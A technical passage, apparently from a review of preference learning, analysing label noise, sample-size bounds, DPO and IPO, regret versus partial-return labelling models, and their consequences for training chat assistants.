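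β² [ p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² ] = β² p(1 − p)

With n labels of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(β√(n p(1 − p))). The table uses β = 1.

| Gap | p | p(1 − p) | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

For large gaps, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−g), so each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of labels needed to estimate the gap's size by about 2.7. The gap's direction, however, is easier to determine when the gap is larger. At a gap of 5, a single label is right 99.3% of the time, while at a gap of 0.2 it takes about 270 labels before the majority is right 95% of the time.

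Beyond a certain accuracy, a more accurate labeller also reveals less about the size of the gap. For a gap of 1, the information each label gives about the gap, β² p(1 − p), is largest at β ≈ 2.4, where about 8% of labels are wrong.

The choice of statistic matters because it determines the gap between the two segments. In the gambling task with a prize of 11, the "safe" and "win" segments differ by 11 in partial return but by only 0.5 in regret. A Boltzmann regret label on this pair carries about 3,500 times as much information about the prize as a Boltzmann partial return label, even after accounting for regret changing by only 0.5 when the prize changes by 1.

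### The exponential factor in sample-size bounds

The same p(1 − p) appears in the standard bounds. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a learner that fits rewards to a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs. They assume that

- the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a known list of d features with length at most L;
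- the unknown weights θ have length at most B and sum to zero;
- the labels are independent draws from the Boltzmann model with β = 1;
- the learner picks the most likely θ within those limits.

If the pairs cover every direction in which θ can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ

root-mean-square error in the fitted gaps ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (w² n) ]

where C is a constant and the average runs over the labelled pairs. The number w is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)), with G the largest possible gap. (The lemma as printed has G = LB, but its proof uses 2LB, which is correct because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L.)

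The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/w². The factor 1/w² is about 90 when G is 2, about 23,000 when G is 5, and nearly 500 million when G is 10. If labellers compare trajectories of H steps instead of single responses, the largest gap, G, can be H times as big, and the factor becomes exponential in H.

The proof relies on the Boltzmann assumption, which makes the curvature of the cross-entropy loss at each labelled pair equal to p(1 − p). That curvature keeps the fitted gap close to the true one. But the bound is probably loose, because the proof allows each label to shift the estimate by as much as 1, although the variance of that shift is also p(1 − p). A large-sample result in the same paper gives the estimate a variance equal to the inverse Fisher information, which grows only as 1/w. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for their policy-learning method,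 but they build it from nearly tied responses with B = 1, so it doesn't show that an exponential factor is unavoidable. Their extension to nonlinear rewards, which would include neural networks, leaves an error term that more data does not remove.

A learned reward that is accurate on the labelled pairs may still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses, A to D, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The dataset compares A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. That one label wrongly favours B about 27% of the time, and the learner may then choose A or B when the best response is D. Its expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. They propose a pessimistic method that scores each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data, which penalises responses that the dataset barely covers. The counterexample also depends on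 noise, because a noiseless labeller would get the single B–C comparison right and the learner would pick D even without pessimism.

### Halving the candidates

Increasing β has the same effect in this model as increasing B, so the bound becomes useless as the noise in the labels approaches zero. Yet a learner that chooses the comparisons can learn extremely efficiently from noiseless labels.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 for every metre of floor it cleans and loses an unknown amount c, between 0 and 16, if it breaks a cup. The learner shows a clip with 8 extra metres and one broken cup next to a clip with neither. A noiseless partial return labeller prefers the first clip exactly when c is below 8, so the label eliminates half the range. The next comparison uses 4 metres if c is below 8 and 12 if not, and each later comparison halves the remaining interval in the same way. Four labels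 leave an interval of width 1, and fourteen leave one narrower than a thousandth.

If labels follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and no clip shows more than one broken cup, each label carries at most ¼ unit of Fisher information about c. The standard error after n labels is therefore at best 2/√n, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 4 million labels. It takes so many because a question that halves the candidate values of c compares two nearly tied clips, and Boltzmann labels on near ties are close to coin flips.

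Constant-flip noise does much less damage. If 5% of labels are wrong regardless of the gap, the chance that all fourteen answers are right is 49%, and one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true c. Asking each question three times and taking the majority uses 42 labels and raises the chance to 90%, provided the errors are independent. The exponential rate therefore depends on labels staying reliable near a tie, but it can hold under a moderate rate of errors unrelated to the gap.

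It also depends on choosing the questions. If the labels are noiseless but the distances are chosen at random, the remaining interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and reaching a thousandth takes about 32,000 labels. With d unknown weights instead of one, each label cuts the space of candidates with a plane, and the learner needs roughly d times as many labels. In some environments, such as the gambling task, no suitable question exists.

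### Three identical labels

Noiseless labels cause a different problem when the learner fits a Boltzmann model to them. Suppose three labels compare response A with response B and all three favour A. With β = 1, the loss for a fitted gap g is

loss(g) = 3 log(1 + e^(−g))

This is 0.94 at g = 1, 0.02 at g = 5 and 0.0001 at g = 10. It always falls as g grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. If one of the three labels had favoured B, the best fit would have been a gap of log 2, or about 0.7.

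This can happen even with a noisy labeller. If A truly wins 80% of the time, three labels all agree 52% of the time, and a pair labelled only once never has conflicting labels. A model that shares weights across many pairs can still have a finite best fit, because a change that fits one label better may fit another worse. But if some reward function gives the preferred option the higher reward in every label, scaling that function up always lowers the loss. The limit B in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues prevents this.

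For ranking two responses an infinite gap is harmless, since A comes out ahead either way. The trouble starts when training weighs the reward against something else. Developers of chat assistants usually train a policy π to maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the language model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as π moves away from π_ref, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). With two responses, the log-odds of A over B are those of the reference model plus g/τ. If g is infinite, the best policy gives B probability zero for every τ, even if the reference model produced B 99% of the time.

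Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the Boltzmann loss, without a separate reward model. It replaces the gap in that loss with τ times the change in log-odds from the reference model. (Contrastive preference learning makes a similar substitution for regret labels.) With three identical labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of B goes to zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues concluded in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the pull towards the reference model weakens as labels become more deterministic, and that small samples make this worse.

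Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model fits the labels imperfectly. Regularisation keeps the differences between the model's rewards finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection, although stopping training early can restore some of it.

### A loss with a finite target

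Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logarithm of the odds, which both methods in effect maximise. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.9% counts as much on that scale as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself, minus the same KL penalty. For each label, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, the loss is

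( log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )²

For each label, the training target is to raise the policy's log-odds of the preferred response by 1/(2τ) and no further. The table shows the optimal probability of A when τ = 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

| Share of labels favouring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% |
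| 99% | 99% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 62% |

IPO can still move the policy far from the reference model when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, unanimous labels raise the probability of A to 99.3%. But τ affects the result no matter how consistent the labels are.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes IPO as free of any preference model. That is true of how labels arise, since the derivation works for any probability p, which Azar and colleagues interpret as the share of people who would prefer A. But noise still changes the target, which for two responses is (p − ½)/τ, because flipping labels at a constant rate ε multiplies p − ½ by 1 − 2ε. Reversing 5% of labels therefore multiplies every target by 0.9, which is equivalent to raising τ by a ninth and changes no target's sign.

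After Azar and colleagues posted their argument in October 2023, two papers found limits to the remedy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a fixed amount to the reference model's log-odds, which may be too little to correct the order of the two responses. If the reference model gives the worse response a probability of 90% and τ = 1, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives it about 85%. Correcting the order requires τ below 0.23. This could be seen as a failure to learn the preference, or as the intended effect of keeping the policy close to the reference model.

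*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) raises a more serious problem. Suppose the labels compare A and B but never a third response, C, which the reference model never produces. IPO fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy can have zero loss while putting most of its probability on C, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Training that starts from the reference model may not reach such a policy, but the loss doesn't prevent it. The proof requires a response to be missing from the data, but it holds for any label probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the noise assumption.

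### Choosing the best response from n labels

A recent result appears to show that noise hardly matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a policy can gain from n comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference model may not exceed D. In their model, responses have independent rewards drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction q of them admissible. They prove that

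gain ≤ s √( 2 min{ D, log(1 + 2qn) } )

for noiseless and Boltzmann labels alike. If D is large and q = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

Noise makes no difference to the ceiling because the proof does not depend on what the labels record. A dataset of n pairs contains at most 2n responses, of which about 2qn are admissible, and nobody can do better than pick the best of those. The ceiling would be the same if the labels gave the exact reward of every response, so the noise assumption is only a convenience here.

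The matching guarantee depends on whether a policy can get near the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2n) responses and compare every pair once. Noiseless labels give the full ranking. With noisy labels, they score each response by the fraction of comparisons it wins and show that the loss from choosing the top scorer goes to zero as n grows. The gain again grows as the square root of log n, but the constant factor now depends on the noise.

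That constant can be very small. The proof needs a lower bound on how quickly p changes with the gap. This rate is p(1 − p) again, and the proof uses its smallest value over all pairs. When the noise scale 1/β equals s, the proof's estimate of the loss stays above one standard deviation until the dataset has about 10³⁵ responses. The estimate also gets worse as β rises, although cleaner labels should make ranking easier. This must be a weakness of the proof, and real performance should be much better.

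Experiments suggest that it is. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the trained model to pick the best of N. They then recorded the highest average true reward across all values of N. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n.

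They then drew the labels from the Boltzmann model, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model. Log n without the square root did about as well in both cases (99.0% and 95.4%), so these runs are better evidence of slow growth than of its exact form. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the predicted pattern emerges clearly. Each fit also has its own intercept and slope, so a good fit under noise doesn't mean that noise is harmless. The labeller was also a model whose errors followed the Boltzmann curve exactly, which a person's may not.

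### Training briefly on partly wrong labels

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how often a trained model ranks new pairs correctly. They consider constant-flip noise at rate ε and Boltzmann noise. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the preferred response's lead once it reaches a set margin.

The setting is simple. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, and these vectors form two clusters on a sphere of dimension d. One answer is right for the first cluster and the opposite answer for the second. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. With at least 25 samples, at least 64 dimensions and clusters far enough apart, Im and Li prove that with high probability the error rate on new pairs is at most

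c exp( −dk² / (5(2 + k)) )

where k measures how tight the clusters are. The bound holds for any ε up to ½ minus a margin proportional to ((2 + k)/k) √(log N / N), where N is the number of samples.

The flip rate appears in the limit on how much noise the theorem tolerates, but not in the error bound. With enough samples, that limit approaches 50%, because most labels in each cluster are still correct and the wrong ones cancel in the average. The proof relies on this correct majority and assumes a particular form of noise only for convenience. Im and Li handle Boltzmann noise by converting it into an equivalent flip rate, with corrections of order 1/d that are negligible for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

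The result also depends partly on stopping training early. Near the start of training, all three losses favor the preferred response in much the same way, so the divergence that separates DPO from IPO has not yet appeared. To check the theorem's assumptions, Im and Li measured the vectors that Llama-3.1-8B produced for a set of statements about personality and behaviour. The vectors' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the cluster mean was 0.96. These statements suit the theorem well because they have two opposite answers, but open-ended responses that differ in many ways at once may not form two clean clusters.

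### Several imperfect sources

The theory of the learner's regret deals with labels that deviate systematically from those of an ideal labeller. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, an agent acts for K episodes, and after each episode M sources compare its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal labeller would prefer the agent's trajectory with probability p*. Each source has its own probability of preferring it, and the source's absolute deviations from p* add up to at most ω over the K episodes.

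If the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and the reward is linear, the proposed algorithm's regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of the two terms. A learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can have regret of ω√K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, the proposed algorithm's expression equals 70 and the pooling learner's equals 2,000. The algorithm achieves the lower regret by giving less weight to episodes for which its model's estimates are still uncertain, where biased labels could do the most harm. If it must also learn the transition probabilities, its regret has another term of order √K, which extra sources don't reduce because they all label the same trajectories.

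The √(K/M) lower bound depends on noise in the labels. Its proof uses one good action that wins with probability slightly above ½ and several others that win exactly half the time, so the learner needs many labels to tell them apart. With noiseless labels, the learner would identify the good action after trying each action about once. The ω term comes from a different construction, in which every label is a fair coin flip although one action is slightly better. The labels therefore contain no information about which action is better, however many sources provide them.

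The upper bound requires p to change smoothly with the gap, which rules out noiseless labels, but the curve doesn't have to be logistic. The bound also avoids the exponential factor because it measures the learner's regret in preference probability and doesn't convert probabilities back into reward. However, the learner must know the curve. If 5% constant-flip noise affects comparisons that the ideal labeller would almost always decide one way, each label probability is off by nearly 0.05. Over 10,000 episodes, ω reaches almost 500 and the bound on loss per episode no longer shrinks, even though the noise doesn't change which option the majority of labels favour.

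## Proof and simulation when regret labels are read as reward

Most developers who fit a reward function to human labels use partial return as the segment statistic, although regret predicted the human labels in the 2022 experiment better. If other people label as those participants did, much of RLHF rests on the wrong statistic, and yet it works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, which Knox and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2024, offers an explanation. The mistake leaves the best behaviour unchanged as long as the highest fitted value in every state is zero. (Misjudging the noise level is a different mistake, which researchers have studied with simulated labellers.)

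### One fitted function, two uses

Partial return and negated regret are both sums over the steps of a segment. Write g for the quantity being summed. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, both preference models then have the same form:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( Σ g over σ₁ − Σ g over σ₂ )

The function g is the reward r if the labeller ranks by partial return, and the optimal advantage A* if the labeller ranks by regret. The program adjusts g until the formula fits the labels, and the calculation is the same whatever the programmer believes g to be. If the labels came from regret, the result is therefore an estimate of A*, even if the programmer calls it "reward".

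A developer who interprets g as a reward trains an agent, here called the *planning agent*, to maximise the sum of g over the whole episode. A developer who interprets it as the optimal advantage can skip that training, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest g. The *greedy agent* picks that action. Some later training methods adopt the greedy approach deliberately.

The greedy agent fails badly if the labels follow partial return. Offered a reward of 1 now or 2 on the next step, it takes the 1 because it maximizes only the immediate value. The planning agent chooses correctly in that case, and also for regret labels if g equals A* exactly. Treating g as a reward is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which statistic people use.

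### Why the exact advantage works as a reward

The proof takes a few lines. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative ones. Now treat these numbers as rewards:

- No reward is positive, so no policy can collect more than 0 from any state.
- Every state offers an action with reward 0, so an agent that always takes such actions collects exactly 0.
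- The optimal value of every state is therefore 0.

The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is then

Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The best actions under the new reward are those with the highest A*, which are also the best actions under the original reward.

The argument has an exception when γ = 1. Suppose an agent can either wait without penalty or collect a prize of 1 and finish. Waiting once loses nothing, so both actions have an optimal advantage of 0, and waiting forever is optimal for an agent rewarded with A*. Under the original reward, waiting forever is suboptimal because it earns 0 instead of 1. Any discounting, or a small penalty per step, removes the exception.

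The proof does not depend on the size of the negative values, which matters when labels are noiseless. Noiseless labels contain only the order of the advantages, and a Boltzmann model fitted to them keeps lowering the values of bad actions. But optimal actions in different states all have zero regret, so comparisons between them are ties, which keep their fitted values equal. If that shared value is 0, the planning agent still behaves optimally, although g no longer measures how bad a mistake is.

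Using A* as a reward is a case of potential shaping, the change r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that leaves optimal policies alone. Set Φ equal to V*, and the average over next states is

E[ r + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

Andrew Ng and his co-authors singled out this choice of Φ in 1999 because it makes the remaining learning problem easy. In a grid where the original reward is −1 for every move, an agent must find the goal before it can tell good moves from bad ones. If the advantage is the reward instead, the agent can judge each move immediately, because a step towards the goal gets 0, a bump into a wall gets −1 and a step away gets −2.

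The discount factor used in planning also no longer matters, because it multiplies a future value of 0. For a labeller with γ = 0.9 who judges the choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 on the next step, waiting has an advantage of 0 and taking the 1 has an advantage of −0.8. An agent that plans with γ = 0.4 on these advantages, which already include the labeller's discounting, still waits. It would take the 1 if it planned on the true rewards with γ = 0.4.

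Knox and colleagues tested the claim about easier learning in 100 random grids with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q values by trial and error. It learned fastest from the exact advantage, more slowly from an advantage fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret labels, and most slowly from the true reward. They had tuned the algorithm's settings on fitted advantages, which may have biased the comparison. The greedy agent did better than all three because it needs no trial and error once it has g, so planning on an advantage wastes effort even when it does no harm.

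### Agents that won't stop, or stop too soon

A fitted advantage function contains errors, including an added constant that labels on equal-length segments can't determine. This constant doesn't affect the greedy agent's choices, because it shifts the values of all actions equally, but the planning agent counts it as reward at every step.

In an example with invented rewards, an agent stands six steps from a goal and next to a trap. Entering the trap gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives −1. The best available return is −6, so entering the trap has an optimal advantage of −10 − (−6) = −4.

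| Move | Optimal advantage | Fitted with +1.5 | Fitted with −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Into a wall | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Into the trap | −4 | −2.5 | −5 |

With an error of +1.5, the planning agent gains 0.5 each time it bumps into the wall, so it keeps bumping and never finishes. With an error of −1, it jumps into the trap because that totals −5, while walking to the goal totals −6. In this task, the planning agent still walks to the goal with any constant error between −0.8 and 1. The greedy agent walks to the goal in every column.

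Real errors also vary from state to state, so Knox and colleagues look at *loops*, segments that begin and end in the same state. Without discounting and with deterministic transitions, the exact advantages around a loop add up to its true reward, because the values of the start and end states cancel. For a fitted g, the sum also includes g's errors. An agent will circle forever if those errors outweigh the loop's negative true reward and make the sum positive.

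If some loop has a positive sum under g, the planning agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it will avoid ending the episode. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent will always end the episode, because continuing forever would accumulate unlimited negative reward. Whether this behaviour helps or hurts depends on the true task.

| Best loop under the fitted values | Ending is truly optimal | Continuing for ever is truly optimal |
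|---|---|---|
| Positive: planning agent never ends | Greedy agent does as well or better | Planning agent does as well or better |
| Negative: planning agent always ends | Planning agent does as well or better | Greedy agent does as well or better |

(The corresponding table in the paper has the two agents the other way round. That contradicts the explanation beside it, since an agent that never finishes can't win a task in which finishing is optimal.)

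Knox and colleagues tested the prediction on 90 small grids of three to ten cells. In 60 of them, every ordinary step gave a reward of −1 and the best policy ended the episode. In the other 30, every ordinary step gave a reward of +1 and the best policy continued for ever. They fitted g to 10, 100 or 1,000 regret labels on segments of one or two steps, with noiseless or stochastic labels, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, or 7%. In 73 of the 75, the agent predicted to do better did so. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

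The match is close, but the prediction came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones used in the runs, so the runs are probably not an independent test. The reasoning about loops is convincing without the runs. It doesn't explain why a particular fit ends up with positive or negative loops, and Knox and colleagues leave this open. They call the resulting bias arbitrary, and a developer can't count on it to favor the right behavior.

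In 30 larger grids with three-step segments, the planning agent did poorly when the labels covered only segments that stayed inside the episode, so the 7% may not be the usual rate of harm either.

### Letting segments run past the end

Knox and colleagues address this problem by adding steps after each episode ends. The agent enters an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and where every step has a reward of 0. Labellers also compare segments that include some of these added steps.

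Two optimal segments show why this helps. In one, the agent takes three steps towards a distant goal. In the other, it reaches the goal in one step and then spends two steps in the absorbing state. Both have zero regret, so the labels split evenly. If g contains an error of c on each real move, the errors total 3c in the first segment and c in the second. Evenly split labels require these totals to be equal, so c must be 0, and the labels now determine the constant.

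In the 30 larger grids, adding such segments improved the planning agent significantly at every training size except the smallest, 300 labels. The greedy agent barely changed. (The figure's caption attributes the improvement to the greedy agent, but the main text and the appendix both attribute it to the planning agent.) The highest fitted value in each state also moved closer to 0, and closer still with more labels, but it didn't settle at exactly 0, so some bias towards or against ending remained.

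The pattern was similar for noiseless and stochastic labels, as expected, since the constant cancels in both cases. With stochastic labels, the planning agent again did poorly without the extra segments, while the other three combinations of agent and data performed more alike than with noiseless labels.

A more direct fix is to subtract the highest fitted value in each state from the values of all actions there, which forces the maximum to 0. In the 90 small grids, this made the planning agent perform exactly as well as the greedy one. Knox and colleagues still advise against it. If the labels came from partial return, g is a true reward, and shifting it separately in each state can change which policy is best. A developer who is confident enough that the labels came from regret to make the shift could skip planning and use the greedy agent.

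### Chat assistants and the missing discount factor

A conversation with a chat assistant is a task with many steps. The state is the conversation so far, an action is a complete response, and the user's reply leads to the next state. Labellers usually compare two responses to the same conversation, so each segment contains one action. Developers fit g to these labels and train the model to give a response with a high g at every turn.

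If g is a reward, this procedure ignores all later turns, which amounts to setting γ to 0, even though rewards in a sequential task are supposed to add up over the task. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of sequential assistants, including ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2, made this choice without explaining it. The labels provide no basis for the choice, since the partial return of a single step is the same for every γ.

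If the labels follow regret, g is the optimal advantage, and the best response at each turn is the one with the highest g, whatever the labeller's γ. The developer runs the same code and gets the same assistant, but no longer has to assume that γ = 0. In a short talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesised that fine-tuning works because annotators give regret-based labels and engineers apply the matching model without knowing it.

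Language models write a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and developers often train that process with reinforcement learning too. This doesn't add planning across turns. The user sees nothing until the response is finished, so the tokens together make up one large action, and the model receives the learned score at the last token.

The two readings have different consequences once a developer changes the procedure. Suppose labellers compare stretches of three responses. Partial return with γ = 0 counts only the first response in each stretch, whereas regret adds up the advantages of all three. The readings also differ if the developer wants a reward function for planning with γ above 0, perhaps so that the assistant can learn from long-term outcomes. Someone who thinks the labels reflect regret then needs to recover a reward function whose optimal advantages match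 the labels. The known method recomputes an approximation of those advantages each time the candidate reward changes, which is hard for a task as large as conversation. Knox adds, as a "scientific act of faith", that a clearer account of an algorithm tends to prove useful later.

The claim that nothing changes in the standard procedure has another problem. A response's optimal advantage assumes optimal behaviour in every later turn, but developers penalise the model for moving away from its reference version, so its later turns won't be optimal. Suppose a clarifying question leads to a conversation worth 10 if the assistant uses the user's reply well and 4 if it doesn't, while answering immediately is worth 6. The question has an optimal advantage of 0 and the immediate answer has one of −4. But if the assistant uses the reply well only 20% of the time, the question is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8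 × 4 = 5.2, so answering immediately is better. Labels that followed regret perfectly would still favour the question and push this assistant towards the wrong response.

### Do labels on one response already include the future?

The success of ChatGPT can't show that its labellers followed regret, because the training procedure is the same whether their labels are read as regret or as reward. The human evidence for regret comes from a grid task in which people could see the goal and the obstacles. But someone rating one turn of a conversation has to imagine what the user will say next and how the assistant will respond.

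Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, doubt that raters can do this. Users usually want a direct answer, but a question may be better when the assistant lacks information. A rater who can't see how the conversation continues will find it very hard to tell which is better. The paper therefore uses comparisons of complete conversations. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, training on these comparisons outperformed single-turn methods. The result shows that feedback on whole conversations can help, but because a prompted language model supplied the preferences, it doesn't show what people's labels on single turns contain.

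By the equivalence that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, partial return and regret differ on complete conversations with the same opening only because partial return also credits the assistant for luck, such as a user who happens to reply helpfully.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) study factual queries that have several possible meanings. They suspect that annotators who see only the conversation so far prefer a complete answer that presumes one meaning over a useful clarifying question. If so, labels on single responses leave out some of the value of later turns, contrary to the regret reading that Knox had proposed a year earlier.

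Their experiment starts with models that have already learned to ask clarifying questions. Each model proposes six questions per query, and the experimenters rank these questions in different ways for further training with DPO. For one ranking, they use a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. For another, they simulate users with different intended meanings, let them answer the question, and count how many then get the answer they expected. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test queries, which measure the overlap between the system's answers and the answers users expect.

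| Base model | No further training | Single-turn reward model | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

If single-turn preferences already reflected the future accurately, the reward model should have picked out useful questions about as well as the simulation. But the reward model's ranking clearly helped with only one of the three models. This is evidence against the regret reading, though not strong evidence. The simulation had the correct answers and the reward model didn't, so part of the simulation's lead may come from better information about the present task. Also, no person labelled any of the candidates, and the experiment compared questions with one another, so it didn't measure whether annotators undervalue questions relative to direct answers.

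More recent work has mostly moved to training over several turns without examining which statistic the earlier labels followed. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a shift from optimising single responses to optimising entire conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes language models' poor planning in long conversations to single-turn training. Under the regret reading, single-turn training on accurate labels would be harmless, so the poor planning would have to come from errors in the labels or in fitting them.

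*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a response by simulating the next few turns and judging the resulting conversation on task success, length and engagement. The score estimates how well the conversation will go if the assistant keeps behaving as it does now. When two responses to the same message are compared, the value of the conversation so far cancels, so the difference in scores is a difference in advantage under the current policy. The regret reading assumes that human labels already reflect a similar quantity, the difference in advantage under the optimal policy.

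On a document-writing task, scoring responses by looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than scoring only the immediate response, even when the immediate score used the same components. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, and those using the forward-looking model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time. Ignoring later turns therefore leads to worse results when the scores cover only the present turn. But those scores came from automatic metrics and a language-model judge, and human labellers may give more weight to later turns.

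In 2026, Kim and colleagues defended the regret reading with psychological research on how people imagine outcomes and alternatives, but they trained on single prompts and mathematical solutions. In a direct test, people would compare single responses without seeing what follows. The experimenters would then continue the conversation many times from each response, ideally with real users, and check whether the labels match the eventual outcomes or only the immediate quality of the responses. None of these studies ran that test. It would need pairs in which the eventual outcome and the immediate quality favour different responses, such as a plausible guess and a good clarifying question, because on most pairs both would favour the same one.

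## Training methods that assume regret labels, and their benchmark results

A training method that assumes labels follow regret has to compute regret during training. This is much harder than computing partial return, because regret depends on the optimal values V* and Q* under each candidate reward function r̂. Finding those values requires solving the whole task for a reward function that the next training step will change.

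### Approximating the optimal values

In 2022, Knox and colleagues approximated these values with successor features. The technique assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as metres of floor cleaned and cups broken. For a fixed policy, a program can estimate the expected total of each feature from any state and action onwards. The program computes these totals only once, because they don't depend on the weights, and combines them with the current weights to get the policy's value. The highest value in a collection of policies serves as an estimate of the optimal value.

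Suppose each metre cleaned earns a reward of 1 and the collection has two policies: a fast one that cleans 8 metres and breaks a cup, and a careful one that cleans 3 metres and breaks nothing. If r̂ gives a penalty of 2 for a broken cup, the estimate of V* is 6. If the penalty rises to 7, the estimate becomes 3, with no further training. If the penalty is still 7 but a policy outside the collection could clean 7 metres and break nothing, V* is 7. The program then gives the careful policy a regret of 0, although its true regret is 4.

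With their approximation, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model led to better policies than the partial return model when each learned from labels simulated with that same model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Knox co-authored, called the existing regret algorithms brittle. They need a reward that is either linear in the right features or stored separately for each state, and researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds.

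### Replacing the advantage with a policy

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) avoids computing optimal values. It starts from a slightly different definition of optimal behaviour, in which the agent maximises

expected Σ [ r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ]

The added term is an entropy bonus. It rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions, and α sets the size of the reward. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). The optimal value is

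V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/α), summed over all actions b

so exp(V*(s)/α) is exactly the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by it gives

π*(a|s) = exp( [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / α ) = exp( A*(s, a)/α )

and taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

With α = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, V* is log(e + 1), or 1.31. The advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, and the policy takes the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%.

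The Boltzmann regret model with β = 1 depends only on sums of advantages, so the policy can now replace them:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( α Σ log π*(a|s) over σ₁ − α Σ log π*(a|s) over σ₂ )

Because π* is unknown, the program puts its own policy π into the formula and adjusts π to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labels. Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning, with no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. If the labeller discounts, each term is also multiplied by γᵗ, and Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to know γ.

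The substitution also removes the constant that labels on equal-length segments can't determine, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited Boltzmann regret labels. They also show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment is a single response and both responses answer the same prompt.

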